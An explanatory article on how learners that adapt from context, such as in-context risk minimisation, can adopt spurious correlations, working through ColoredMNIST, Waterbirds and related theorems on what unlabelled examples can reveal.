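# Spurious correlations in learners that adapt to a test environment from context

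## What is a spurious correlation, and what does it mean to learn from context?

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a relation between some property of an input and its correct label that holds in the data a model learned from but changes elsewhere. Most research on the problem concerns classifiers, programs that assign labels to inputs such as photographs. Engineers train a classifier by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output, until its answers match the labels people gave to a collection of examples. Any regularity that improves the match can end up in the weights, including regularities that reflect how people collected the examples more than what the labels describe.

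Some models also adapt after training. They read a few examples from a new setting and change their predictions without changing their weights. Examples from a new hospital or a new camera contain the accidental regularities of that setting, so this adaptation could either correct a spurious correlation or introduce a new one.

The standard example of a spurious correlation is the one between cows and green pastures. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) reports the labels a commercial recognition service gave to three photographs of cows. It labeled cows on an alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For one picture of cows by the sea, its top five labels included "water" and "beach" but no animal, and for another, the closest label was "mammal". *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) turned this observation into a thought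 experiment. Most pictures of cows are taken in green pastures and most pictures of camels in deserts, so a network that labels green landscapes "cow" and beige ones "camel" does very well, but it mislabels a cow on sand.

Researchers use "spurious" in different senses. In statistics it usually means "not causal", but a correlation that is not causal can still help with prediction. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of the tide, which correlates with the brightness of the night because both follow the moon. Moving the water would not change the light, so the correlation is technically spurious, yet it is dependable and could be useful. Arjovsky and colleagues instead call a correlation spurious when there is no reason to expect it to hold in the future as it did in the past. This is the sense that matters for a model facing new conditions.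 A strong correlation in the training data can still be spurious, and *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out that its coefficient can even be one. For example, if every cow in a collection of images stands on grass, the collection gives a model no way to separate the animal from the grass.

### Environments and stable features

An environment, or domain, is a set of conditions under which people collect data, such as a particular hospital, city or camera. Each environment $e$ has its own joint distribution $P^e(X,Y)$ of inputs $X$ and labels $Y$. In a study by Beery and colleagues, each environment is the location of a camera trap, a fixed camera that takes a picture when an animal passes. They used images from twenty locations in the American Southwest and trained a classifier on ten of them. Its error rate was 19% on test images from familiar locations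 and 41% on those from new ones. The overall mix of species was similar in both test sets, so it probably does not explain the higher error rate.

Domain generalisation is the attempt to close this kind of gap. The learner gets labelled data from several training environments and must then perform well in environments that contributed nothing to training. Researchers usually write the aim as a worst-case problem:

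$$\min_h \max_{e} R^e(h)$$

Here $h$ is the predictor and $R^e(h)$ is its risk in environment $e$, meaning its expected loss (a numerical penalty for wrong answers) on data from $e$. The maximum is over every environment the predictor might meet. Nobody has data from all of these environments, so nobody can compute the maximum, and every practical method must assume something about what the seen and unseen environments share.

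Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the ordinary way to train a model, pools the data from all the training environments and picks the predictor with the lowest average loss. Arjovsky and colleagues imagine that 80% of the cows in one country appear on green pasture and 90% in another. If camels appear on sand at the same rates and the two animals are equally common, a green background indicates a cow with probability 0.8 in the first country and 0.9 in the second. Using the background lowers the average loss when the animal's shape is hard to make out, so ERM will use it. On a coast where 20% of cows stand on grass and 20% of camels on sand, a predictor that used only the background would be wrong 80% of the time.

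The shape of a cow, by contrast, indicates "cow" equally strongly in all three places. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (Eastwood, Singh and colleagues, 2023) defines a feature $X_S$ as stable if the conditional distribution $P(Y \mid X_S)$ does not depend on the environment, and a feature $X_U$ as unstable, or spurious, if $P(Y \mid X_U)$ does. Whether a feature is stable therefore depends on which environments are considered. If 80% of cows had been pictured on grass in each country, the background would have looked stable across the training data. The difference between 80% and 90% is the only sign in the data that the background is unstable, and shuffling the two collections together removes that difference.

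An invariant predictor uses stable features only. Arjovsky and colleagues define it through a representation, a function that extracts some information from the input and drops the rest: the predictor is invariant if a single classifier on top of that representation is optimal in every environment at once. They also give a small linear example that shows how far ERM can stray from this. A variable $X_1$ causes the target $Y$, and $Y$ in turn causes $X_2$:

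$$X_1 \sim N(0,\sigma^2), \qquad Y = X_1 + N(0,\sigma^2), \qquad X_2 = Y + N(0,1)$$

The variance $\sigma^2$ differs between environments. Least-squares regression of $Y$ on both variables gives $X_1$ a weight of $1/(\sigma^2+1)$ and $X_2$ a weight of $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$. These weights are about 0.09 and 0.91 when $\sigma^2 = 10$, and about 0.05 and 0.95 when $\sigma^2 = 20$. Nearly all the weight goes to $X_2$, an effect of the target, because it is the less noisy predictor. Regression on $X_1$ alone gives it a weight of exactly 1 whatever the variance. If a new environment fixes $X_2$ at a million, only the regression on $X_1$ alone still works.

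However, an unstable feature still carries information about the label within any one environment, so an invariant predictor, which ignores that feature, will usually do worse there than a predictor tailored to that environment. The predictor with the lowest expected loss in an environment is that environment's risk minimiser. For example, the risk minimiser for a country where 90% of the cows stand on grass uses the grass to help predict the label.

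### Two ways to learn from context

A model needs information about an environment to adapt its predictions to it. An in-context learner gets this information from its input, which contains a context (a set of examples from the environment) and a query (the example to be labeled). The model processes both in one forward pass, a single run of computation from input to output. Most in-context learners are transformers, neural networks that process a sequence by weighing each element against others in it.

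In one form of learning from context, the context has no labels. For example, a model classifying a photograph from a camera at a new site may look at earlier, unlabelled photographs from that camera. An older approach, marginal transfer learning, summarises the earlier inputs, such as by averaging their features, and gives the predictor this summary along with the new input. In *Context is Environment*, Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues (2023) objected that an average dilutes the useful information in any single example. They proposed in-context risk minimisation (ICRM), which trains a transformer to predict each label from the input and the earlier unlabelled inputs from the same environment. The labels are used as training targets but never enter the context.

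The other form supplies labelled examples and then a query. Large language models made this form familiar. Given the text "France-Paris Italy-Rome Spain-", a model infers from the two pairs that the task is to name capitals and continues with "Madrid". Harutyunyan, Darbinyan and colleagues (2024), in *In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations*, studied the same ability in transformers that they trained from scratch on image classification. Their sequences have the form $(x_1, y_1, \ldots, x_k, y_k, x_{k+1})$, and the model must predict $y_{k+1}$. A labelled context shows the correlation because it pairs each background with an animal, whereas an unlabelled context shows only how common grass is.

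A model may not use the context it is given. If the mapping from inputs to labels is the same in every training sequence, the model can store that mapping in its weights and ignore the examples that precede the query. Researchers call this in-weights learning, and judging from the model's outputs, it can look like in-context learning until the task changes.

Both forms differ from test-time adaptation, which *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023) describes as adapting a pre-trained model to unlabelled data when the distribution has shifted. The typical method changes some of the model's weights at test time. Tent, for example, adjusts the model so that its predictions on the test inputs have lower entropy, meaning they are more confident. Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues (2024), in the conference version of *Context is Environment*, note that test-time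 adaptation often updates parameters towards a hand-designed objective, whereas an in-context learner updates none. Clearing the in-context learner's context therefore restores the original model. The term "test-time adaptation" sometimes has a broader meaning. *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (Xiao and Snoek, 2024) sorts more than 400 papers by which component a method adjusts, and its categories include the prompt and the input sample as well as the model. Only the narrower sense, in which weights change, contrasts with learning from context.

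### ColoredMNIST and Waterbirds

Two datasets appear often in this literature. Both are artificial, because experimenters have to control a spurious feature to measure how much a learner relies on it.

Arjovsky and colleagues made ColoredMNIST from MNIST, a collection of grey images of handwritten digits. Each image first gets a provisional label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9. A random flip then reverses the label of a quarter of the images, which limits the accuracy of predictions from the digit's shape alone to 75%. Finally, the image gets a colour, red for label 1 and green for label 0, but a second random flip gives some images the other colour. Only the rate of this second flip differs between environments.

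| Environment | Shape matches label | Colour matches label |
|---|---|---|
| First training environment | 75% | 80% |
| Second training environment | 75% | 90% |
| Test environment | 75% | 10% |

Colour is the better clue in both training environments but is usually misleading at test time. A network that Arjovsky and colleagues trained with ERM reached 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% in the test environment, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Using colour alone would give 85% and 10%, so the network had learned mostly colour. The same kind of network trained on grey images scored 73.0% in the test environment, close to the 75% ceiling for any invariant predictor. A predictor that reversed the colour rule, predicting 0 for red and 1 for green, would score 90% there. Eastwood and colleagues start from this gap between 75% and 90% when they argue that spurious features are worth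 using, provided that the model can learn how to use them in the current environment.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues introduced Waterbirds in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and mallards, from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land. The two labels and two backgrounds make four groups, two large ones in which bird and background match and two small ones in which they don't. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. The validation and test sets, which hold 1,199 and 5,794 images according to *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023), split each type of bird evenly between the backgrounds.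 The correlation therefore disappears at test time, whereas in ColoredMNIST it reverses. The training data are also a single pool, not divided into environments that would show that the link between background and label is unstable.

Average accuracy hides the problem when few examples break the correlation, so Sagawa and colleagues also report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy across all combinations of label and background. A standard image network trained with ERM scored 97.3% on average, with the groups weighted as in the training set, but only 60.0% in its worst group. It had classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land, so it had evidently memorised the exceptions without learning anything from them that carried over to new images. With GroupDRO, which minimises the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss, Sagawa and colleagues raised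 worst-group accuracy to 86.0%, but only when they stopped training early, before the network could fit every example.

Worst-group accuracy is still a common measure on these datasets. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) uses it on both, and also tests on a version of Waterbirds with corrected labels. However, a good score for a group such as waterbirds on land reflects only the particular examples in the test set, and may not hold for others. When the same paper changed the makeup of the minority groups, the performance of one earlier method, PDE, fell by about 34.7%.

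### The warning of 2023

Gupta and colleagues describe their method as "zooming in" on the risk minimiser of the test environment as the context grows. This is clearly desirable in most of the settings they had in mind, such as a new writer's handwriting or a new hospital's microscope slides. In the test environment of ColoredMNIST, it would mean switching from shape to reversed colour, which would help only as long as the colours kept their reversed relation to the labels. Near the end of the paper, they caution that further work must ensure that such models do not home in on "toxic spurious correlations with high predictive power in certain environments". The conference version, published a year later, repeats the sentence unchanged. The caution leaves open whether learners that use context actually do this, and under what conditions.

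## Why would a learner that reads its context adopt a spurious correlation?

A learner that adapts to its context will use a spurious correlation if doing so lowers its training loss. ICRM's loss depends only on how well the model predicts labels within each environment and contains no term that separates stable features from unstable ones. If a green background predicts "cow" in one country, using it lowers the loss, just as using the animal's shape does. The theorems about ICRM describe a model that minimises this loss perfectly, so they also show when such a model would rely on the background.

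### How ICRM works

The training data are triplets $(x_i, y_i, e_i)$ of an input, its label and its environment. Each training step picks one environment at random and draws $t$ examples from it, such as $t$ tissue images from a single hospital. The inputs form a sequence $x_1, \ldots, x_t$, and the transformer predicts a label for each of them. For $x_j$ it has the context $c_j = (x_1, \ldots, x_{j-1})$, which is empty when $j = 1$. The step then adjusts the weights to reduce the total loss over the sequence:

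$$\sum_{j=1}^{t} \ell\big(h(x_j; c_j),\, y_j\big)$$

One sequence therefore trains the model at every context length from 0 to $t-1$. The environment label only determines which examples share a sequence, and the model never receives it as input.

At test time, inputs arrive one by one from a new environment. The model labels each input, and that input then joins the context for the next one. Gupta and colleagues used contexts of up to 100 inputs and a transformer with the architecture of GPT-2, an early language model. They state that the test inputs must come from one environment, or from environments that change slowly.

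Gupta and colleagues illustrate their objection to averages with a function that returns the fraction of context values larger than the query. A predictor that computes this fraction from an average of smooth features of the context needs as many features as the context has examples. A single attention layer, the part of a transformer that compares elements of a sequence, can approximate it with very few parameters. The individual inputs contain more detail than an average, which can help a model identify its environment, but that detail covers spurious features as well as stable ones.

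### What the theorems guarantee

The guarantees rest on a property of cross-entropy, a loss equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. At any context length, the expected loss splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\ell(h(X;C),Y)] = H(Y \mid X, C) + \mathbb{E}\,\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P(Y \mid X,C)\,\|\,h(X;C)\big)\big]$$

The first part, the conditional entropy, is the uncertainty about the label that remains once the query and context are known, and no model can reduce it. The second part measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones, and it is zero only when they match. The best possible model therefore outputs $P(Y \mid X, C)$ at every context length.

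With an empty context, this is simply $P(Y \mid X)$ over the pooled training data, which is what ERM estimates. An ideal ICRM model without context therefore makes the same predictions as ERM. With a long context from a training environment, its loss approaches that of a predictor that knows the environment $E$:

$$\lim_{t \to \infty} H(Y \mid X, C_t) = H(Y \mid X, E)$$

The right-hand side is the loss of the environment risk minimiser. The proof traps the loss between two bounds:

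$$H(Y \mid X, E) \;\le\; H(Y \mid X, C_t) \;\le\; H(Y \mid X, b(X, C_t))$$

Here the function $b$ uses the query and the unlabelled context to estimate the properties of the environment that affect the query's label. The lower bound holds because the context adds no information about the label once the environment is known. The upper bound holds because an estimate computed from the context contains no more information than the context. If the estimate converges to the truth as the context grows, the upper bound falls to the lower one.

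The theorem assumes that such a function $b$ exists, which means that unlabelled inputs reveal how inputs relate to labels in their environment. Whether they do depends on the data. A companion result shows that even one context example lowers the best achievable loss, and each further example lowers it again, provided that the environment affects the inputs and that inputs and environment together contain everything relevant to the label.

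### New environments and Voronoi cells

The guarantee is narrower for environments absent from training. It assumes that the inputs of each class follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution whose mean and covariance depend on the environment. A vector $\gamma_e$ then describes environment $e$ completely by listing the frequency, mean and covariance of class 0, followed by those of class 1. Swapping the two halves gives a vector $\delta_e$ that describes an environment with the same inputs but opposite labels.

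A Voronoi cell is the region of space closer to one given point than to any of the others. Here the points are the vectors $\gamma_e$ and $\delta_e$ for all the training environments. A new environment is in the Voronoi cells of the training environments if the nearest of these points is a $\gamma_e$, meaning that the new environment resembles some training environment more than it resembles any of them with the labels swapped. Gupta and colleagues prove that, for all such environments, some in-context algorithm makes optimal predictions when the context is infinitely long. The 2023 preprint stated the theorem without requiring an infinitely long context.

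The proof constructs the algorithm, which first estimates $\gamma_e$ for each training environment from labelled data. At test time, it fits a mixture of two Gaussians to the unlabelled context. The fit finds the two clusters but not their labels, because swapping the clusters leaves the mixture unchanged. The algorithm therefore compares both ways of assigning the labels with the training environments and keeps the closer match.

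Suppose a one-dimensional problem has one training environment, in which class 0 is centred on −1 and class 1 on 1, with both classes equally common and equally spread out. A new environment that differs only in its two centres lies in the training cell whenever class 0 still has the lower centre. The theorem therefore covers some environments that are very different from the training data, such as one with class 0 centred on 40 and class 1 on 45. If class 0 is instead centred on 1 and class 1 on −1, the environment is outside the cell. Its unlabelled inputs look exactly like those in training, so the algorithm gives both clusters the wrong label. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the best predictor would be right 97.7% of the time and this algorithm 2.3%. A longer context would not help, because the algorithm already identifies the clusters perfectly.

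The theorem shows that an algorithm with this guarantee exists, but not that a transformer trained with ICRM would behave the same way, inside the cells or outside them. An extension to inputs that pass through a smooth, invertible transformation adds conditions on the variety of the training data but uses the same matching step, so it can swap the labels in the same way.

### The best predictor in each environment

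The environment risk minimiser uses any feature that helps to predict the label within its environment. Theorem 1 also gives the condition $I(Y; E \mid X) > 0$ for ICRM to outperform ERM, meaning that the environment carries information about the label that the input lacks. This happens when $P(Y \mid X)$ differs between environments.

*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) constructs several coloured-digit datasets in which $P(Y \mid X)$ varies between environments, and another in which selecting pairs of digit and colour makes their correlation vary while $P(Y \mid X)$ stays the same. Knowing the environment would not help an ideal predictor on that last dataset. The promised advantage over ERM therefore requires the relation between inputs and labels to change between environments, which is what happens with spurious features.

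ColoredMNIST makes the consequence easy to calculate. Separate random flips determine how well shape and colour match the label. For a given label, the two are therefore independent, and their evidence adds up on the scale of log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the two labels. Let $s$ be 1 for the digits 5 to 9 and −1 for the others, let $c$ be 1 for red and −1 for green, and let $p_e$ be the probability that the colour disagrees with the label. If the labels are equally common, then

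$$\ln \frac{P(Y=1 \mid s, c)}{P(Y=0 \mid s, c)} = s \ln 3 + c \ln \frac{1-p_e}{p_e}$$

The weight of shape is $\ln 3$, or about 1.10, because shape matches the label three times out of four. The weight of colour is 2.20 in the training environment where it matches 90% of the time, 1.39 in the one where it matches 80% of the time, and −2.20 in the reversed test environment. In the 90% environment, a red 3 has log-odds of −1.10 + 2.20 = 1.10 for label 1, which is a probability of 75%. The probability is 57% in the 80% environment and about 4% in the reversed environment.

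Colour has the larger weight in all three environments, so the best guess always follows colour, using whichever correlation between colour and label holds in that environment. Shape affects only how confident the guess should be. The table gives the accuracy of five predictors, assuming they recognise every shape perfectly, and their average cross-entropy in the reversed environment. A predictor that always gave each label a probability of one half would have a cross-entropy of 0.69.

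| Predictor | Accuracy, 90% environment | Accuracy, 80% environment | Accuracy, reversed environment | Loss, reversed environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk minimiser of the 90% environment | 90% | 80% | 10% | 1.70 |
| ERM on both training environments | 90% | 80% | 10% | 1.38 |
| Risk minimiser of the 80% environment | 90% | 80% | 10% | 1.17 |
| Shape only | 75% | 75% | 75% | 0.56 |
| Risk minimiser of the reversed environment | 10% | 20% | 90% | 0.28 |

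*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) also reduces the task to one bit for shape and one for colour, and reports that the ERM predictor is wrong 90% of the time after the reversal. The predictor's square loss is 0.985, almost twice the 0.5 it would get by always predicting the midpoint between the labels.

These numbers depend on colour being the stronger clue. In another version from the same paper, shape matches the label 90% of the time and colour 80% or 75%. Shape then has a weight of 2.20 and colour at most 1.39, so the best guess in training always follows shape. A predictor that kept the training weights would still be right 90% of the time after colour reversed, though its probabilities would be inaccurate.

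According to *Fishr* (2021), which seeks invariance, a model trained on the same dataset should ideally ignore colour and rely on shape. Arjovsky and colleagues also sought invariance, and hoped to eliminate colour by using the difference in its correlation with the label between the two training environments. ICRM can instead use this difference to give colour a weight of 1.39 in one environment and 2.20 in the other.

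An ICRM model trained only on these two environments would not adapt to the reversal, even if training had succeeded perfectly. Its output $P(Y \mid X, C)$ would be a weighted average of the correct predictions for the 80% and 90% environments, with weights that depend on the context. For every image, both predictions favour the label that colour indicated in training, so any weighted average does too. The model would therefore score 10% in the test environment, whatever the context. Unlabelled images can contain evidence of the reversal, in how often each colour appears with each shape, but nothing in training links that evidence to a reversed rule.

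If training had also included reversed environments, an ideal model would rely less on colour when it was uncertain about the environment. Suppose the context leaves a probability $q$ that colour matches the label 90% of the time and $1-q$ that it matches 10% of the time. Colour then matches with probability $0.1 + 0.8q$. It predicts the label better than shape only if this probability is above 75% or below 25%, which requires $q$ to be above 81% or below 19%. Otherwise, the best guess follows shape.

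### Three separate failures

Adapting to a correlation can fail in three ways. The learner may misidentify its environment, the queries may come from a different environment than the context, or the correlation may hold for the queries but still be harmful or fragile to use.

A learner misidentifies its environment when it adapts to a different environment from the one it is in. The Gaussian algorithm does this outside its Voronoi cells, and the ideal ICRM model does it in the reversed environment of ColoredMNIST. This can be worse than not adapting. If the context made a model certain that it was in the 90% environment, its loss under the reversal would be 1.70, compared with 1.38 for ERM. Both models would be right 10% of the time, so accuracy would not show the difference. More varied training environments or a more informative context could prevent this error.

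Better identification does not help when the environment changes between the context and the query. For example, if a hospital replaces its scanner after the model has read a hundred images from the old one, the model can be entirely right about those images and still apply the wrong rule to the next one. The theorems exclude this case by assuming that the context and the query come from the same environment, and Gupta and colleagues drew each test sequence in their experiments from a single environment. They tested ICRM on shifts such as new handwriting, rotated digits and unfamiliar hospitals, and left correlation shifts, where the link between a feature and the label changes, to future work.

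Colour can become a worse predictor than shape even when only a small share of the queries comes from a different environment. Suppose the context comes from the 90% environment and a fraction $r$ of the queries comes from the reversed one. Predicting from colour is then correct with probability $0.9 - 0.8r$, which falls below shape's 75% once $r$ exceeds 19%. If the context comes from the 80% environment, the threshold is only 7%.

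A correlation can also hold for every query and still be a bad basis for decisions. A lender's model might read recent applications from a city and, from what it learned in other cities, infer that applicants from one district default more often. The inference may be correct and may improve the model's accuracy, yet it would lead the lender to reject people because of where they live. Other correlations are fragile. A mark that one ward puts on its X-rays may predict a disease very well until the ward changes its routine, and the model's accuracy before the change would not reveal this risk. A longer context solves neither problem and may strengthen the model's reliance on the feature. Whether the gain in accuracy justifies the risk depends on the consequences of the decisions, which the loss does not measure.

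Decisions can also affect the correlation itself. In *Context-Adaptive Inference*, a review of models that adjust to context, Yao, Jia and colleagues (2026) warn of feedback loops in recommendation, hiring and credit scoring, where a model changes the data it later relies on. They connect this to selective labels, where a decision determines which outcomes anyone observes. The lender never finds out whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, so a correlation between district and default could persist in its records after disappearing from the city.

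### What "toxic" could mean

Gupta and colleagues use "toxic" only once in the 2023 paper, in the warning itself, and do not define it. They warn that learners will "zoom in" on such correlations, and they use the same phrase for what ICRM is meant to do. If the phrase means the same thing in both places, the warning concerns correlations that hold in the test environment but are harmful or fragile. It would then apply even to a model that works exactly as the theorems describe.

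However, the "certain environments" in which the correlations have high predictive power could also be training environments. The warning would then cover a model that misidentifies a new environment and applies a familiar rule to it. The paper follows the warning with a quotation from work on cognition by Andersen, Miller and Vervaeke about balancing efficiency in the current environment against resilience to disturbances. That fits fragile correlations and changed queries better than unfair decisions. The word could cover all of these, and the text does not make clear which was intended.

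### Can context reveal what is invariant?

Gupta and colleagues also argue that context can make a model more invariant. Their example is a regression in which the target depends on one input, $x_1$, and on the average of another input, $x_2$, over the environment:

$$y = \alpha x_1 + \beta m_e + \varepsilon, \qquad m_e = \mathbb{E}[x_2 \mid E = e]$$

For instance, $y$ could be the yield of a field, $x_1$ the amount of fertiliser, $x_2$ a single temperature reading at the field, and $m_e$ the average temperature of the region. The reading matters only as a clue to the regional average. ERM has no access to that average, so it uses the reading, a spurious feature, in its place. A model that also receives the averages of $x_1$ and $x_2$ as context does not need the reading, and gives $x_1$ its true weight $\alpha$, $m_e$ the weight $\beta$, and the reading a weight of zero.

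ERM also misjudges $x_1$ if the two inputs are correlated within environments. When $x_1$ averages zero in every environment, its weight under ERM is

$$\alpha' = \alpha - \frac{\sigma_{12}\,\beta\,\delta}{\sigma_1^2(\sigma_2^2 + \delta) - \sigma_{12}^2}$$

Here $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$ are the variances of the two inputs within an environment, $\sigma_{12}$ is their covariance, and $\delta$ is the average of $m_e^2$. If $\sigma_{12}$ is 0.5 and all the other quantities on the right are 1, ERM gives $x_1$ a weight of 0.71 instead of 1 and $x_2$ a weight of 0.57 instead of 0. ERM's error in a new environment grows with the variance of $x_1$, unlike the error of the model that knows the averages.

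The example simplifies ICRM by supplying the averages directly, whereas the real method has to learn to compute them from the sequence. This affects the claim by Gupta and colleagues that ICRM keeps the correct weight on $x_1$ even with no context at test time. The claim is true of a model that always had the averages during training and receives a zero in their place at test time. But an ordinary ICRM model also trains on empty contexts, and by the paper's first result, it makes the same predictions as ERM when it has no context, so it has the same bias.

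The example answers only part of the worry. Its environment shifts the target by an amount that unlabelled inputs reveal, and the coefficient $\beta$ is the same everywhere, whereas in ColoredMNIST the environment changes the weight of colour itself. The log-odds formula above is still invariant in the sense that it holds in every environment once $p_e$ is known. Gupta and colleagues also note that zooming in does not give an invariant predictor over the original inputs, but often gives an invariant mechanism over the inputs and context together. However, a predictor that applied the formula perfectly would still follow colour on every image, so this kind of invariance does not stop a model from relying on a spurious feature or make that reliance fair or safe.

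It also gives no protection when the queries come from a different environment than the context. In the regression, if the context has an average of $m$ and the queries' environment has an average of $m'$, the expected squared error rises by $\beta^2(m - m')^2$. The model uses a regional average that may be out of date instead of a noisy temperature reading from the field itself.

Gupta and colleagues illustrate their view with smoking, which does not cause cancer in every case. Adding other causes, such as diet, genetic predisposition and the number of cigarettes, to the description makes the relation more nearly invariant. In the extreme case, the environment contains a single smoker, and the outcome always follows. They acknowledge that making the relation more invariant in this way also narrows the environment. This is a serious limitation, because a rule that holds for one smoker cannot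 be used to predict the outcome for the next, and almost any correlation is stable if the conditions are narrow enough.

### Spurious adaptation

Yao and colleagues use the term "spurious adaptation" for adapting to unstable or confounded features, which predict the outcome within the training environments but not across them. They distinguish it from overfitting, where a model with too little data adapts to noise. More data or stronger regularisation, which limits how closely a model fits its training data, can reduce overfitting. But a spurious correlation may be strong and precisely measured, so more data from the same environments only confirms it. They locate the failure in "the direction of adaptation, not its degree". A model built to adapt readily will rely on a strong spurious signal over a weaker stable one, and the mistake appears only when the environment changes.

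The review argues this but does not test it experimentally. The calculation for ColoredMNIST supports its main point, since more images from the two training environments would only make the estimate of colour's larger weight more accurate. The review also claims that models with more or fewer parameters adopt the same shortcut. This is plausible for a feature as simple as colour, but a small network may be unable to detect a subtler one. The definition best fits a model that carries a training correlation into an environment where it no longer holds. A correlation that still holds but does harm is closer to what the review calls feedback loops.

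Yao and colleagues name two remedies, changing the training environments and adding an explicit constraint that favours invariant features. On ColoredMNIST, the two would give an in-context learner different predictors. If the reversed environment were added to the other two in training, with all three weighted equally, colour would match the label in 60% of the pooled data, and its weight under ERM would drop to 0.41, below the 1.10 of shape. ERM would switch to shape and score 75% in every environment. An ICRM model would still benefit from colour, because a context that identified the environment would show which way colour correlated with the label, and the model could score 90%, 80% and 90% in the three environments. An invariance constraint would remove that gain and keep the model at 75%. The added environment would help the ICRM model detect a reversal, but the model would remain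 vulnerable if the colours changed after it had read its context.

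## What can unlabelled examples reveal about a correlation?

A context without labels can still contain evidence about a spurious correlation, because other features also predict the label. If colour and shape both predict the label well, for example, they will usually agree with each other, and a learner can observe this agreement without labels.

### How often shape and colour agree

In ColoredMNIST, shape matches the label with probability 0.75 and colour matches it with probability $p$, independently given the label. The two clues agree when both are right or both are wrong:

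$$P(\text{agree}) = 0.75p + 0.25(1-p) = 0.25 + 0.5p$$

Shape and colour therefore agree on 70% of images in the 90% environment, 65% in the 80% environment and 30% in the reversed one. Counting the agreements in a large set of images gives $p$ without labels. One image reveals almost nothing, because agreement and disagreement are both common in all three environments. Separate counts of colours and shapes don't help either if the labels are equally common, because half the images are then red and half show a digit from 5 to 9 in every environment. Only the pairing of colour and shape differs, so a learner that reduces its context to averages must include a feature that records this pairing.

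Fifteen images are enough to tell the 90% environment from the reversed one with a 5% chance of error, if we check whether shape and colour agree on more than half of them. The two training environments are much harder to tell apart because their agreement rates differ by five percentage points. With 100 images, the longest context that Gupta and colleagues used, even the best cut-off on the agreement rate gives the wrong training environment about 30% of the time. With 1,000 images, the error rate is about 5%.

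A model also gains little in training from telling the training environments apart. Knowing the environment with certainty lowers the best possible cross-entropy from 0.354 to 0.346 and never changes the best guess. If training included the reversed environment with equal weight, the same knowledge would lower the best possible cross-entropy from 0.547 to 0.323.

A learner trained on agreement rates of 65% and 70% must extrapolate far to reach 30%. The straight line $p = 2a - 0.5$, where $a$ is the agreement rate, passes through the points for both training environments and gives the correct value of 0.1 in the reversed one. But countless other curves pass through the same two points, and they all have the same training loss as the line.

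The ideal ICRM model only averages the rules of its training environments, so it would not extrapolate. Disagreements are more common in the 80% environment than in the 90% one, so a context with 30 agreements in 100 images favours the 80% environment by about 5,000 to 1. The model would apply that environment's rule and still predict from colour as it did in training, even though the correlation has reversed.

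### What a larger sample cannot settle

Counting agreements gives the right answer only if shape still matches the label 75% of the time and is still independent of colour given the label. Unlabelled images cannot confirm either assumption.

Suppose shape and colour agree on 30% of images. This could happen either because shape matches the label 75% of the time and colour 10%, or because shape matches it 25% of the time and colour 90%. The second case is the first with every label flipped, so the images look the same in both, but the best prediction for each image is reversed. The first case is more plausible given the training data, where shape was stable and colour was not, but only if shape remains stable in the test environment.

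*Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) gives a geometric example of the same problem. A learner has labelled data from a source environment and unlabelled data from a target environment, and must decide which of two coordinates to keep. The possible target environments differ only in how their points are labelled, so no amount of this data can show which coordinate to keep.

The independence assumption matters just as much. If shape is still 75% accurate but its errors may be correlated with colour's, a 70% agreement rate is consistent with colour matching the label anywhere from 45% to 95% of the time. At the upper end, the two clues are always right when they agree, and colour is right in most of the disagreements. At the lower end, shape is right in every disagreement, and the clues are often wrong together. Even with a million images, the agreement rate would be known very precisely but this range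 would be no narrower.

*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* proves that, under the independence assumption, a learner can use its predictions from stable features to work out how to use the unstable ones. This works even if the stable predictions are barely better than chance, provided there are enough unlabelled data. If shape matched the label only 51% of the time, for example, telling the 90% environment from the reversed one with a 5% chance of error would take more than 10,000 images instead of 15.

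Unlabelled examples are generally limited in what they can reveal because different relations between inputs and labels can produce the same inputs. According to *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026), when the joint distribution may change without restriction, more unlabelled inputs improve the estimate of the input distribution but cannot be used to determine which of the compatible relations produced it. Methods that work without labels assume some link between the old and new environments, which rules out some of these relations in advance.

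*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion about estimating a classifier's accuracy in a new environment. If the classifier is unrestricted, its accuracy can be estimated only if the labelled source data, the new inputs and the assumptions about the shift together determine $P(Y \mid X)$ in the new environment, so no single method can work for every kind of shift.

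The assumption can change how strongly a mark on a hospital scan indicates disease. Suppose half the patients at one hospital have a disease, and the mark appears on the scans of 80% of those patients and 20% of the others. The mark is then on half of all scans, and a patient with the mark has the disease with probability 80%. At a second hospital, the mark is on 62% of scans, which fits two explanations equally well. If the disease is more common there but produces the mark at the same rates, 70% of patients must have it, and a patient with the mark has it with probability 90%. If $P(Y \mid X)$ has stayed the same instead, that probability is still 80%.

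Unlabelled inputs are sufficient when an environment's input distribution determines how its inputs relate to its labels. Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning*, write this condition as $P_{Y|X} = F(P_X)$, where the function $F$ is the same for every environment. They treat environments as random draws from a population and prove that, under this condition, the best predictor that receives both the query and the input distribution does as well in almost every environment as the best predictor for that environment.

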